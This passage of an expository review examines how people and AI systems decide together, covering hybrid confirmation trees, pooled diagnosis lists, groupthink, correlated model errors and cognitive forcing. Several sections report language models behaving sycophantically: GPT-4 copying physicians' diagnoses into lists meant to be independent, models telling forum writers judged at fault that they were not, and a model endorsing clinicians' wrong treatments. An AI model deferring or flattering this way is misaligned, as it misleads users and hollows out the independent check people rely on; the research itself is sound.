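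The model's second opinions may have been worse because they weren't independent. The text physicians pasted in already contained their answers, and the model didn't always disregard them as instructed. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the model went first. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

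The sample was small, and the researchers analysed it after the trial. The 3% is also surprisingly low for physicians who had the model's list in front of them, so the true gap may be narrower. But a physician who finds her diagnoses on the machine's list will probably take this as confirmation, when the machine may only have copied them from her. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train them on ratings from people who like agreement. The reply about the fever was correct, but the model might also have deferred to a physician who was wrong.

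The trial can't show how much the discussion itself contributed. Of the 43 physicians who answered first, 14 wrote nothing to the model beyond the case and their answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading its output. Goh's earlier trial used the same cases and found almost no benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement. They may be right, but their physicians also had more experience with such models and had to submit every case to the model, whereas Goh's only had access to one. The model's view didn't always help. In the group that answered first, it raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

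### A second person as tiebreaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose keeping person and machine apart. Their procedure for yes/no decisions, the hybrid confirmation tree, works like this:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the machine's answer.
2. The machine judges the same case without the person's answer.
3. If the two agree, their answer is final.
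4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and her answer decides it.

Suppose each person is right in 80% of cases, the machine is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. Write h for a person's accuracy and m for the machine's. The final decision is right with probability

h·m + h·(1 − m)·h + (1 − h)·m·h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The others cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person picks the right side. In 1,000 cases, that gives:

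| First person | Machine | Cases | Second opinions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 680 | 0 | 680 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | 120 | 96 |
| Wrong | Right | 170 | 170 | 136 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 1,000 | 290 | 912 |

Person and machine disagree in 29% of cases, and the final accuracy is 91.2%, which is better than either of them alone.

If the machine were only an adviser, the first person would have to settle those 290 disagreements herself. She would need to settle 80% of them correctly to match the tree. The physicians in Chanda's dermatology study settled about 64% correctly, a rate that would give a final accuracy of about 87% here. The tiebreaker has an easier job because she only has to judge the patient, while the first person has to decide whether to give up an answer she has just given.

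Calling in a second person only when the first disagrees with the machine would require 290 second opinions per 1,000 cases. A clinic where one person judges each case would need 29% more human judgements. A clinic where two people already judge every case would need about a third fewer, because the machine would replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first.

For yes/no decisions, the tree gives the same result as a vote between two people and the machine. The only difference is that the tree saves the second person's time when her vote couldn't change the outcome. The machine therefore has as much voting power as AESER had, but it takes no part in discussion. Every decision has the support of at least one person who reached it without the machine's influence. That comes close to the independent human judgement that the British parliamentary committee asked for, although the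 machine and a colleague can still outvote the person who saw the patient.

### How the tree did on recorded judgements

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting lesions during colonoscopies, detecting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. For each case, they took every pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared these decisions with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

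The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. The comparison favours the tree somewhat, because 22% to 49% of its cases went to a second person, while the advised person never had that help. Some of the gain therefore comes from asking another human.

The results for disagreements show where the rest came from:

| Machine's answer | Advised person settled it correctly | Tiebreaker settled it correctly |
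|---|---|---|
| Right | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their own first answer, which helped when the machine was wrong and hurt when it was right. The tiebreaker accepted far more correct machine answers but also far more wrong ones. Because the machine was right in 77% of all cases, the tree gained more than it lost, though it might not have with a much less accurate machine.

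The 47% also shows that the formula is too optimistic in assuming that errors are independent. If they were, the tiebreaker would be as accurate when the machine was wrong as when it was right. People and machines often get the same cases wrong, so 91.2% is close to a best case.

The tree also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 kinds of explained AI advice, and it was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

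For the same reason, it matters who breaks the ties. The weakest third of participants did 17 points better than with AI advice when one of the best third broke the ties, but slightly worse when one of the weakest did. A hospital could therefore let trainees judge first and have senior doctors settle only the disagreements, which would take less of their time than checking everything.

Nobody in these datasets was using the tree, so the recorded judgements can't show two effects it might have in a working clinic. The second doctor would know that a request for her opinion meant a disagreement, and she might guess which side the machine was on. The first doctor might take less care because she knew that a machine and perhaps a colleague would judge the case too.

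### Pooling numbers and lists

When both sides give a probability, a clinic can average the two instead of calling a second person. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* tested this for a condition in which the nerve bundle joining the halves of a baby's brain is missing. The machine's score got 70% of the weight when the clinician was junior and 50% when she was senior. Senior clinicians were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% with the machine's score averaged in, a difference of about one case in a test of only 100.

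Diagnosis often has more than two possible answers, so a tiebreaker may add a third. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) developed a way to pool ranked lists of diagnoses. They matched different names for the same disease, then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They weighted the points according to how accurate each source had been on other cases, then added them up.

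Here is a simplified example in which all three sources have the same weight:

| Diagnosis | Physician | Model A | Model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| Pneumonia | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.83 |
| Heart failure | 1/3 | not listed | 1 | 1.33 |

Pulmonary embolism wins even though neither model put it first.

Zöller and colleagues applied the method to 2,133 written cases, with more than 40,000 lists from physicians and one list per case from each of five language models. The five models combined were more accurate than 85% of the physicians, but mixed groups beat groups made up only of physicians or only of models. Adding a physician to the models raised accuracy, and adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians generally helped more than adding another physician.

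The physicians contributed because they made different mistakes from the models. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, often in first place. The models also listed many diagnoses that physicians had missed.

According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, mixed groups have a greater advantage on open-ended questions than on yes/no ones. One likely reason is that an open-ended question has many possible wrong answers, so group members who are wrong are less likely to agree than on a yes/no question, where there is only one wrong answer.

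Like the hybrid confirmation tree, these groups were only simulated, and the physicians never worked together or with the models. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old, and newer ones probably leave fewer mistakes for a physician to correct. The finding that a single physician still improves a panel of models needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

### What a vote leaves out

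A vote doesn't pass on information. Suppose a radiologist knows that a shadow on a mammogram is a scar from an operation, but the software flags it as suspicious. A second radiologist who hasn't heard about the operation may side with the software, outvoting the only person who knew the relevant fact. The clinic could avoid this by noting the operation in the file the second radiologist reads, without revealing the first one's verdict. But that works only if someone realises beforehand that the fact matters, and in a conversation such a fact often comes up only because the other side got something wrong, as with the patient's fever.

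People also bring personal experience and beliefs to a discussion. In a pilot for their study, Ma and colleagues collected 226 comments from participants, and about a third drew on these rather than on the data. One participant gave extra weight to the statement of purpose because it lets applicants show who they are in their own words. Some such reasons are insights and some are prejudices. Discussion lets the other side question them, whereas in a vote they influence the result without anyone hearing them.

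A defendant or patient who asks why a decision went against him also needs more explanation than a vote count. The people who voted could each give their reasons, but those reasons may differ, and the person who must sign the decision may have voted against it.

Conferring may also teach people something. When Ma and colleagues' participants deliberated, their accuracy tended to rise from one applicant to the next, though the trend fell just short of significance. No such trend appeared with explained advice. In the tree, a doctor who was wrong learns nothing unless somebody tells her how the case ended. When she and the machine are both wrong, as in 30 of the 1,000 cases above, their agreement closes the case, whereas a discussion would offer a chance to catch the error.

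But conferring takes time. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, too long for any screening programme to spend on every scan. Conferring can also make the result worse. A doctor can give up a right answer because the machine argues fluently for a wrong one, and a compliant machine can drop a right answer when the doctor disagrees. Once either has influenced the other, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

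None of these studies had the same people confer on some cases and vote on others, so they don't show which works better with equal staff. A clinic could combine the two by having person and machine judge each case separately, accepting their answer when they agree, and having them confer only when they disagree. In the example above, they would confer on 290 of every 1,000 cases, and a second person would be called in only if conferring didn't settle the case. Everett's second-opinion procedure was close to this. The main change would be to have the software send the model the case before the physician's answers, so that the model couldn't copy them.

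## How does groupthink arise between people and machines?

A clinic that closes a case whenever person and machine agree treats their agreement as evidence. Among people, agreement can be poor evidence, and the best-known explanation is groupthink, a theory that the psychologist Irving Janis published in 1972. He used the word for how people in a close-knit group think when they want to agree more than they want to examine the alternatives. According to EBSCO's *Groupthink*, he based much of the theory on case studies of the advisers to four American presidents. One case was the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles that President Kennedy approved in 1961.

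According to The Psychologist, the symptoms of groupthink include pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion that everyone agrees, and "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information. Such a group discusses only a few options, ignores new information about the risks of its choice, and makes no backup plan.

The theory became famous much faster than researchers tested it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, still described the body of empirical research as small but growing. Montgomery College's *Groupthink* counts fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, reports that earlier experiments had given the theory "only weak support", although its own experiments did produce poor decisions by strengthening a group's identity and threatening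 its members' self-esteem. The encyclopedia article *Group think* reports a later argument that newer evidence doesn't support blaming groupthink for the Bay of Pigs or the escalation in Vietnam. So Janis's account is more useful as a list of things to look for than as an established explanation.

### What carries over to a machine

*Group decision making*, Collins's course notes, distinguishes between people who go along with a group because they learn from others and people who do so because they worry about their standing. A knowledgeable colleague's support for a project is evidence in its favour, but if she is wrong, she can mislead everyone else. Other people know, or think they know, that the group is wrong and keep quiet to protect their reputation.

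The first reason applies to machines. Software that is right 85% of the time is worth consulting, and a radiologist who relies on it will sometimes adopt its mistakes. Software can also narrow the options, for example by highlighting three diagnoses out of seven. It can have the effect of a mindguard if its summary of a patient's file leaves out the one test result that doesn't fit.

Loyalty and fear of exclusion mostly don't carry over from human groups to work with machines, because contradicting a risk score doesn't strain a relationship with a colleague. But other people can still create social pressure. A radiologist may worry about a manager who counts her overrides, and a judge who releases someone against the tool's recommendation can't cite that recommendation to defend his decision.

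Groupthink between a person and a machine also differs from automation bias. A radiologist who clears a scan because the software didn't flag it shows automation bias, and the harm is one wrong decision. It becomes human-machine groupthink when she or the clinic then counts the software's matching answer as a separate opinion, and the clinic closes the case without the second reading that might have found the tumour. Groupthink can also happen without automation bias, because the software may have taken its answer from her.

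### What an agreed answer is worth

Take the earlier example of a person who is right 80% of the time, a machine that is right 85% of the time, and a second person, also right 80% of the time, who settles their disagreements. If the errors are unrelated, person and machine are both wrong in 3% of cases. Suppose instead that they are both wrong in 12%, while each is as accurate as before:

| Per 1,000 cases | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
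|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 770 |
| Only the person right | 120 | 30 |
| Only the machine right | 170 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 120 |
| Second opinions needed | 290 | 110 |
| Final answer right | 912 | 858 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 95.8% | 86.5% |

The procedure now does barely better than the machine alone. An agreed answer is wrong about 13% of the time instead of 4%. Yet a clinic that didn't know the right answers would probably think things had improved, because agreement has risen from 71% to 89% and the clinic needs far fewer second opinions.

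*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that would reveal the problem. The measure is the share of answer pairs with at least one error in which both answers are the same wrong answer. In the example, that share is 9% with unrelated errors (30 of 320) and 52% with shared ones (120 of 230). The clinic can calculate it only if it knows which answers were wrong.

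A person and a machine can make some of the same errors without influencing each other. For example, a tumour behind dense tissue is hard for either to see. But they can also come to share errors because the person saw the machine's answer first, the machine learned from people's past decisions, the machine adapts to what the person has told it, or the person's colleagues use the same machine.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

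Suppose the person in the example sees the machine's answer before judging, adopts it in half of the cases, and judges the rest independently. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%, because the machine is more accurate than she is. But the final accuracy after second opinions falls from 91.2% to 88.1%, and an answer they agree on is right 89.5% of the time instead of 95.8%. A hospital that measured only each doctor's accuracy would conclude that it should show doctors the machine's answer first. That may be the right choice if each doctor works alone, as in the trial where physicians did at least as well when they read GPT-4's analysis first. But it weakens a procedure that depends on comparing two judgements.

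Adding more people doesn't necessarily help if they all see the same machine prediction. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether defendants from Broward County would reoffend within two years. Each worker saw a short profile with eight facts and a yes/no prediction based on the COMPAS score. 93 workers decided alone, and the other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three who had to agree on an answer in a chat room. Everyone practised on nine profiles, with feedback, and then judged six more.

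| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the machine | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Final answer right | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed the machine more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. In a pilot, people who hadn't seen the machine's prediction matched it only 42% of the time, so most of the extra agreement came from seeing the prediction.

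The chat logs show how this may have happened. Many groups opened with the machine's prediction and then discussed whether it was reasonable. Some members cited it to support their own view, and others used it to end an argument, like the worker who wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This is the reverse of the hybrid confirmation tree, because the machine broke ties between people who had already seen its answer.

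A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that when two or three people agreed with the machine, their agreement was almost no evidence that it was right, although it would look like strong evidence to anyone reading the result. The machine was right on about 57% of the profiles. The chance that it was right rose only to about 59% when a group agreed with it, and to about 61% when a single person did.

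The groups also rejected some wrong predictions, and they were more confident in doing so than individuals were (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups reject the machine when one member has a strong opinion and follow it when everybody is unsure. The groups were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, whereas individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants.

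Groups whose members weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently relied on the machine less, but they were no more accurate. There were only 13 of these groups. The task was also very hard. People in the pilot were right 47.5% of the time, so following the machine was sensible for most of them. Professionals who know each other and the work might behave differently.

### Learning from past decisions

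A machine can share people's errors before anyone uses it, because people produced the decisions it learned from. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed an error from people to a machine and back to other people:

1. Fifty people saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
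2. The researchers trained a neural network on those answers. On new sets, it answered "sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged 300 sets. Each time they gave their own answer, then saw the network's and could change theirs. Before this stage they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. During it, their own first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time, and 61.4% in the last block.

The network amplified the bias because it learned from inconsistent answers, with people right only 63% of the time. When the faces are a poor guide to people's answers, a network can match more of those answers by favouring the more common one. The researchers confirmed this with extreme cases. When they trained the network on correct answers, with just enough switched to create a 3-point bias, its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad"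 every time. A network trained on unbiased correct answers was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias.

This should worry anyone who trains software on decisions that experts often disagree about, such as those on bail and child protection. The Colorado and Allegheny scores predict whether officials and judges will remove a child from home. If officials and judges have tended to remove children from a certain kind of family too readily, the scores will reflect that, and a social worker with the same tendency will find that the scores match her judgment. Mammography software is safer in this respect when its makers train it on biopsy results and later diagnoses rather than on radiologists' opinions.

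In the third step, participants always recorded their own judgement before seeing the network's answer, but they still became more biased because they had learned from its answers to earlier sets. A radiologist who has used the same software for a year may therefore be less independent than this procedure assumes, even if she never sees the software's answer before giving hers.

The same chain with people in place of the network didn't increase the bias, partly because people were less likely to switch to another person's answer. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with another person, compared with 33% of disagreements with the network. The rate was 32% when the researchers presented other people's answers as an AI's, and 17% when they presented the network's answers as a person's. The label had more effect on switching than the answers did, but both contributed to the bias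 that people learned.

People may not notice this influence. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with help from several algorithms. One algorithm was always correct and another overestimated by about 25 points on average. The biased algorithm shifted people's own estimates by about 2 points, and the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two had equal influence by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking staff whether the software affects their judgement is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

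The accurate algorithm's effect shows that people can also learn good habits from machines, which is a reason not to keep the two apart altogether. The bias may also be smaller in clinics, because the participants had only half a second to look at the faces, and experienced radiologists who learn how their cases ended should be harder to influence.

### A machine that agrees with its user

A language model can also copy the person's answer. GPT-4 was supposed to list diagnoses independently, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses far more often when she had entered them first. In the running example, if the machine adopted the person's answer in half of the cases, final accuracy would fall to 85.6%, compared with 88.1% when the person copies the machine. Accuracy is lower because the person makes more errors than the machine, and the machine now repeats them.

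It is unclear how often current models do this in clinical or legal work, but they do it a lot when people ask about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, Cheng and colleagues gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they weren't at fault.

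In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and others talked to a version that didn't. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

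That preference is a problem for any organisation that chooses software by asking staff which system they like, because the most popular system may be the least useful as a check. The evidence is indirect, because no test can settle who was right in a quarrel with a friend the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. The experiment also compared two models with each other, so some of the gap may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves.

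### When colleagues use the same model

A doctor who is unsure about a machine's answer can ask a colleague, but if the colleague consults the same machine, he or she may just repeat its answer. In the running example, if the second person always sided with the machine, the final accuracy would fall to 85%, the same as the machine's, even though the records would show that two people had looked at every disputed case.

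Getting a second opinion from a different model helps less than one would hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

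Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would fall for the same ones. Models also have fewer errors to share as they improve. But the reason two models make the same mistake hardly matters to someone who wants a second opinion.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows what this does to a vote. Models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of them. (The vote's handicap is that a user may not know beforehand which model is best.)

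When the answers are probabilities, one can calculate how much another model adds. If n forecasters make errors of similar size and the errors of each pair have correlation r, the variance of their average error, compared with one forecaster's, is

[1 + (n − 1)·r] / n

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three such models reduces the variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were unrelated. The paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and at 0.2 the reduction would be 53%. The comparison with people is loose because the human figures come from earlier research, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

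Shared errors can also affect a person's chances at several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with only about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. But an applicant whom the models misjudge can't rely on another employer to judge him differently, and each further rejection will seem to confirm the first.

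### Is it really groupthink?

None of these experiments took place in a workplace. Chiang's participants were anonymous online workers without expertise. Glickman and Sharot's study used Prolific's online panel, according to Prolific's *Affective Brain Lab*. Cheng's participants discussed their private lives, and the comparisons of language models used test questions, forecasts and simulated hiring. There is also little research on groups. Most studies pair one person with one AI system, according to *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* (Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues, 2022).

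The closest thing to evidence from real work comes from the Kenyan clinics, where several of the language model's most serious mistakes were endorsements of a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Such an endorsement gave the clinician reason to feel more certain, but nobody established whether the model had adapted to the clinician's draft or just missed the error. Penda's clinicians and the Dane County judge went against their machines often enough to show that professionals don't generally drift into agreement with them. To find out how reliable their agreement is when it does occur, a hospital would need some staff to judge cases without the machine, then compare both sets of answers with the patients' outcomes.

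"Groupthink" best fits Chiang's experiment, in which real groups needed a consensus and sometimes gave up arguing to reach one. It fits Glickman and Sharot's less well, since their participants learned a bias alone and under no pressure to agree. When two language models make the same mistake, "correlated errors" is the more accurate term, because neither model influenced the other. The choice of word affects how an organisation responds, because Janis's theory of groupthink suggests making dissent easier, for instance by appointing a devil's advocate. That could have helped some of the groups in the chat room, but a radiologist who has learned to overlook the same tumours as her software has no disagreement to voice.

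## How can workers be kept critical of machine predictions?

Permission to disagree with a machine is not enough for a worker who has absorbed its mistakes. Researchers have tried making people think before they accept advice, changing the form of the advice, showing people how their cases ended, adding someone to raise objections, hiding some of the advice, and training. Any of these might make workers more suspicious, but general suspicion of an accurate machine will mostly fall on correct answers. A remedy therefore has to prevent more errors when the machine is wrong than it causes when the machine is right, but many studies report only the errors prevented.

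### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes a person think before accepting advice. Doctors used it long before they had AI, for instance by pausing before a diagnosis or explicitly ruling out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to machine advice. They argued that people find it tiring to weigh each recommendation and its explanation, so they usually form a general impression of how good the machine is and follow or ignore it accordingly. Requiring people to think at the moment of decision should interrupt this habit.

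In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

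| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, although people still did much worse than those who had no AI. But it made no real difference to overall accuracy, which rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the gain there would alone have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. People must therefore have done about 5 points worse on the meals where the AI was right.

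The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. A wait is easy to add to software, but it can slow the work a lot. In the German mammography study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each scan that the software had tagged as normal, so adding a 30-second wait would almost triple that time.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did better with the designs they liked and trusted less. They worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When a correct answer required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing raised these people's score on the AI's mistakes from 2% to 11%. Other people's score rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so whether forcing helps one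 group more depends on the measure.

Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

What people are made to think about may matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system proposed a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, some participants answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question may not have helped, and may even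 have been harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose safeguards by asking staff which ones they like. It is unclear whether the questions would help radiologists reading mammograms, because a risk score comes without a plan whose assumptions they could examine.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing machine

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving their own answer before seeing the machine's helps physicians notice that the machine has broken down. The 48 participants were 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. They were told that the system had been right 96% of the time in earlier testing.

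Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others listened, gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the researchers set the AI to get nine, six, five and finally none right. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

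Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so those who answered first must have ended up with the AI's answer 48% of the time.

The physicians had often classified the sound correctly at first and then given up the right answer. Their first answers didn't become less accurate over the blocks, but their confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported 96% led the physicians to question themselves rather than the machine.

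That reaction was reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, the machine really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the machine will be right 89% of the time. A physician who believed the instructions should have switched to the machine's answer nearly every time. Answering first showed her that she and the machine disagreed, but not which of them was wrong.

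She could have learned more from how often she and the machine disagreed. With those figures, she would expect to disagree with a working machine in 27% of cases and with one that is always wrong in 75%. Few participants seem to have inferred from their disagreements that the machine had become less reliable. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

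It is harder to explain why answering first would be worse than seeing the advice first. When physicians answer first, each of the machine's errors may openly contradict them and wear down their confidence. Physicians who already know the machine's answer may instead listen to the recording to test it. The study didn't test either explanation, and the gap may be partly due to chance. The difference between the groups did change significantly over the four blocks. But by a rough calculation from the published figures, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so it is safer to conclude only that answering first didn't help.

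The breakdown was also unusual, because real software is more likely to get worse gradually or intermittently than to be wrong every time. The mismatched pictures make it impossible to say what caused the results in the last block, and every participant went through the blocks in the same order. Physicians in a clinic could also examine the patient, but they would have other work to do and less reason to expect a test.

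Even if answering first doesn't make physicians more critical, a clinic could still use their first answers. In the last three blocks, these unassisted answers were more accurate on average than the final ones. If a clinic kept the first answer and sent every disagreement with the machine to a colleague, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, the physician would have no chance to change her answer after seeing the prediction. Answering first may also help preserve skills, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, but it takes extra time on every case.

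### One recommendation or several

Another approach is to give less direct advice, so that the physician has to do some of the reasoning. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 American critical-care physicians. To treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, physicians have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

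The AI system finds the 100 most similar situations in past patients' records, groups them by treatment and ranks the treatments by how many of those patients died in hospital. The researchers estimated from the records of 6,928 other patients that its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage seemed to disappear in several kinds of complex case. The experiment used six complex cases, so the physicians were getting help with the kind of case where the system seemed weak.

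Chance determined whether a physician saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also judged one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose one with the top rating:

| What the physician saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | If physicians had always followed the advice |
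|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms was significantly better or worse than no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. One would expect the opposite if people think more carefully when a machine gives them less information.

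Physicians given a single recommendation chose the recommended treatment more often than physicians without advice did, whether or not the recommendation was good. But when it was poor, they often seem to have used it as a starting point and chosen a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the advice on vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. An experiment that records only whether physicians accept or reject advice can't detect it.

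Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had been given a single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Some physicians who saw several options complained that the options contradicted each other. The longer lists may have drawn attention away from the patient.

The experiment used only six cases, so adaptation may have worked because the best treatments happened to be close to the recommended ones. In other cases, a physician who slightly adjusted a bad recommendation might still choose a bad treatment. The lists also weren't a full test of Miller's evaluative AI, which would have given the physician evidence for and against the treatment she had in mind. Still, the experiment is good evidence that withholding a direct recommendation doesn't reliably make experts more critical.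 Warning physicians to avoid certain treatments even did some harm. When the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose the listed treatments in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% without advice.

### Explanations and outcomes

An explanation helps a worker reject bad advice only if she can tell a good explanation from a bad one. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A radiologist can easily check an explanation that points to a spot on the image, but a judge can check little in one that lists ten features of a defendant's past and their weights.

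Where she can't check the reasoning directly, she could learn from experience which explanations tend to accompany right answers. For that she needs outcome feedback, which means finding out the correct answer after each case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that most experiments don't allow this kind of learning. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis gave participants such feedback. The typical study had a single session, 30 cases and no practice.

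The researchers compared how each combination of person and machine did against the better of the two alone, using the same measure as the meta-analysis:

| | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People who got explanations of the machine's predictions but never learned the outcomes did worse with the machine than the better of the two did alone. When people also got feedback on outcomes, the estimated difference is positive, but its interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

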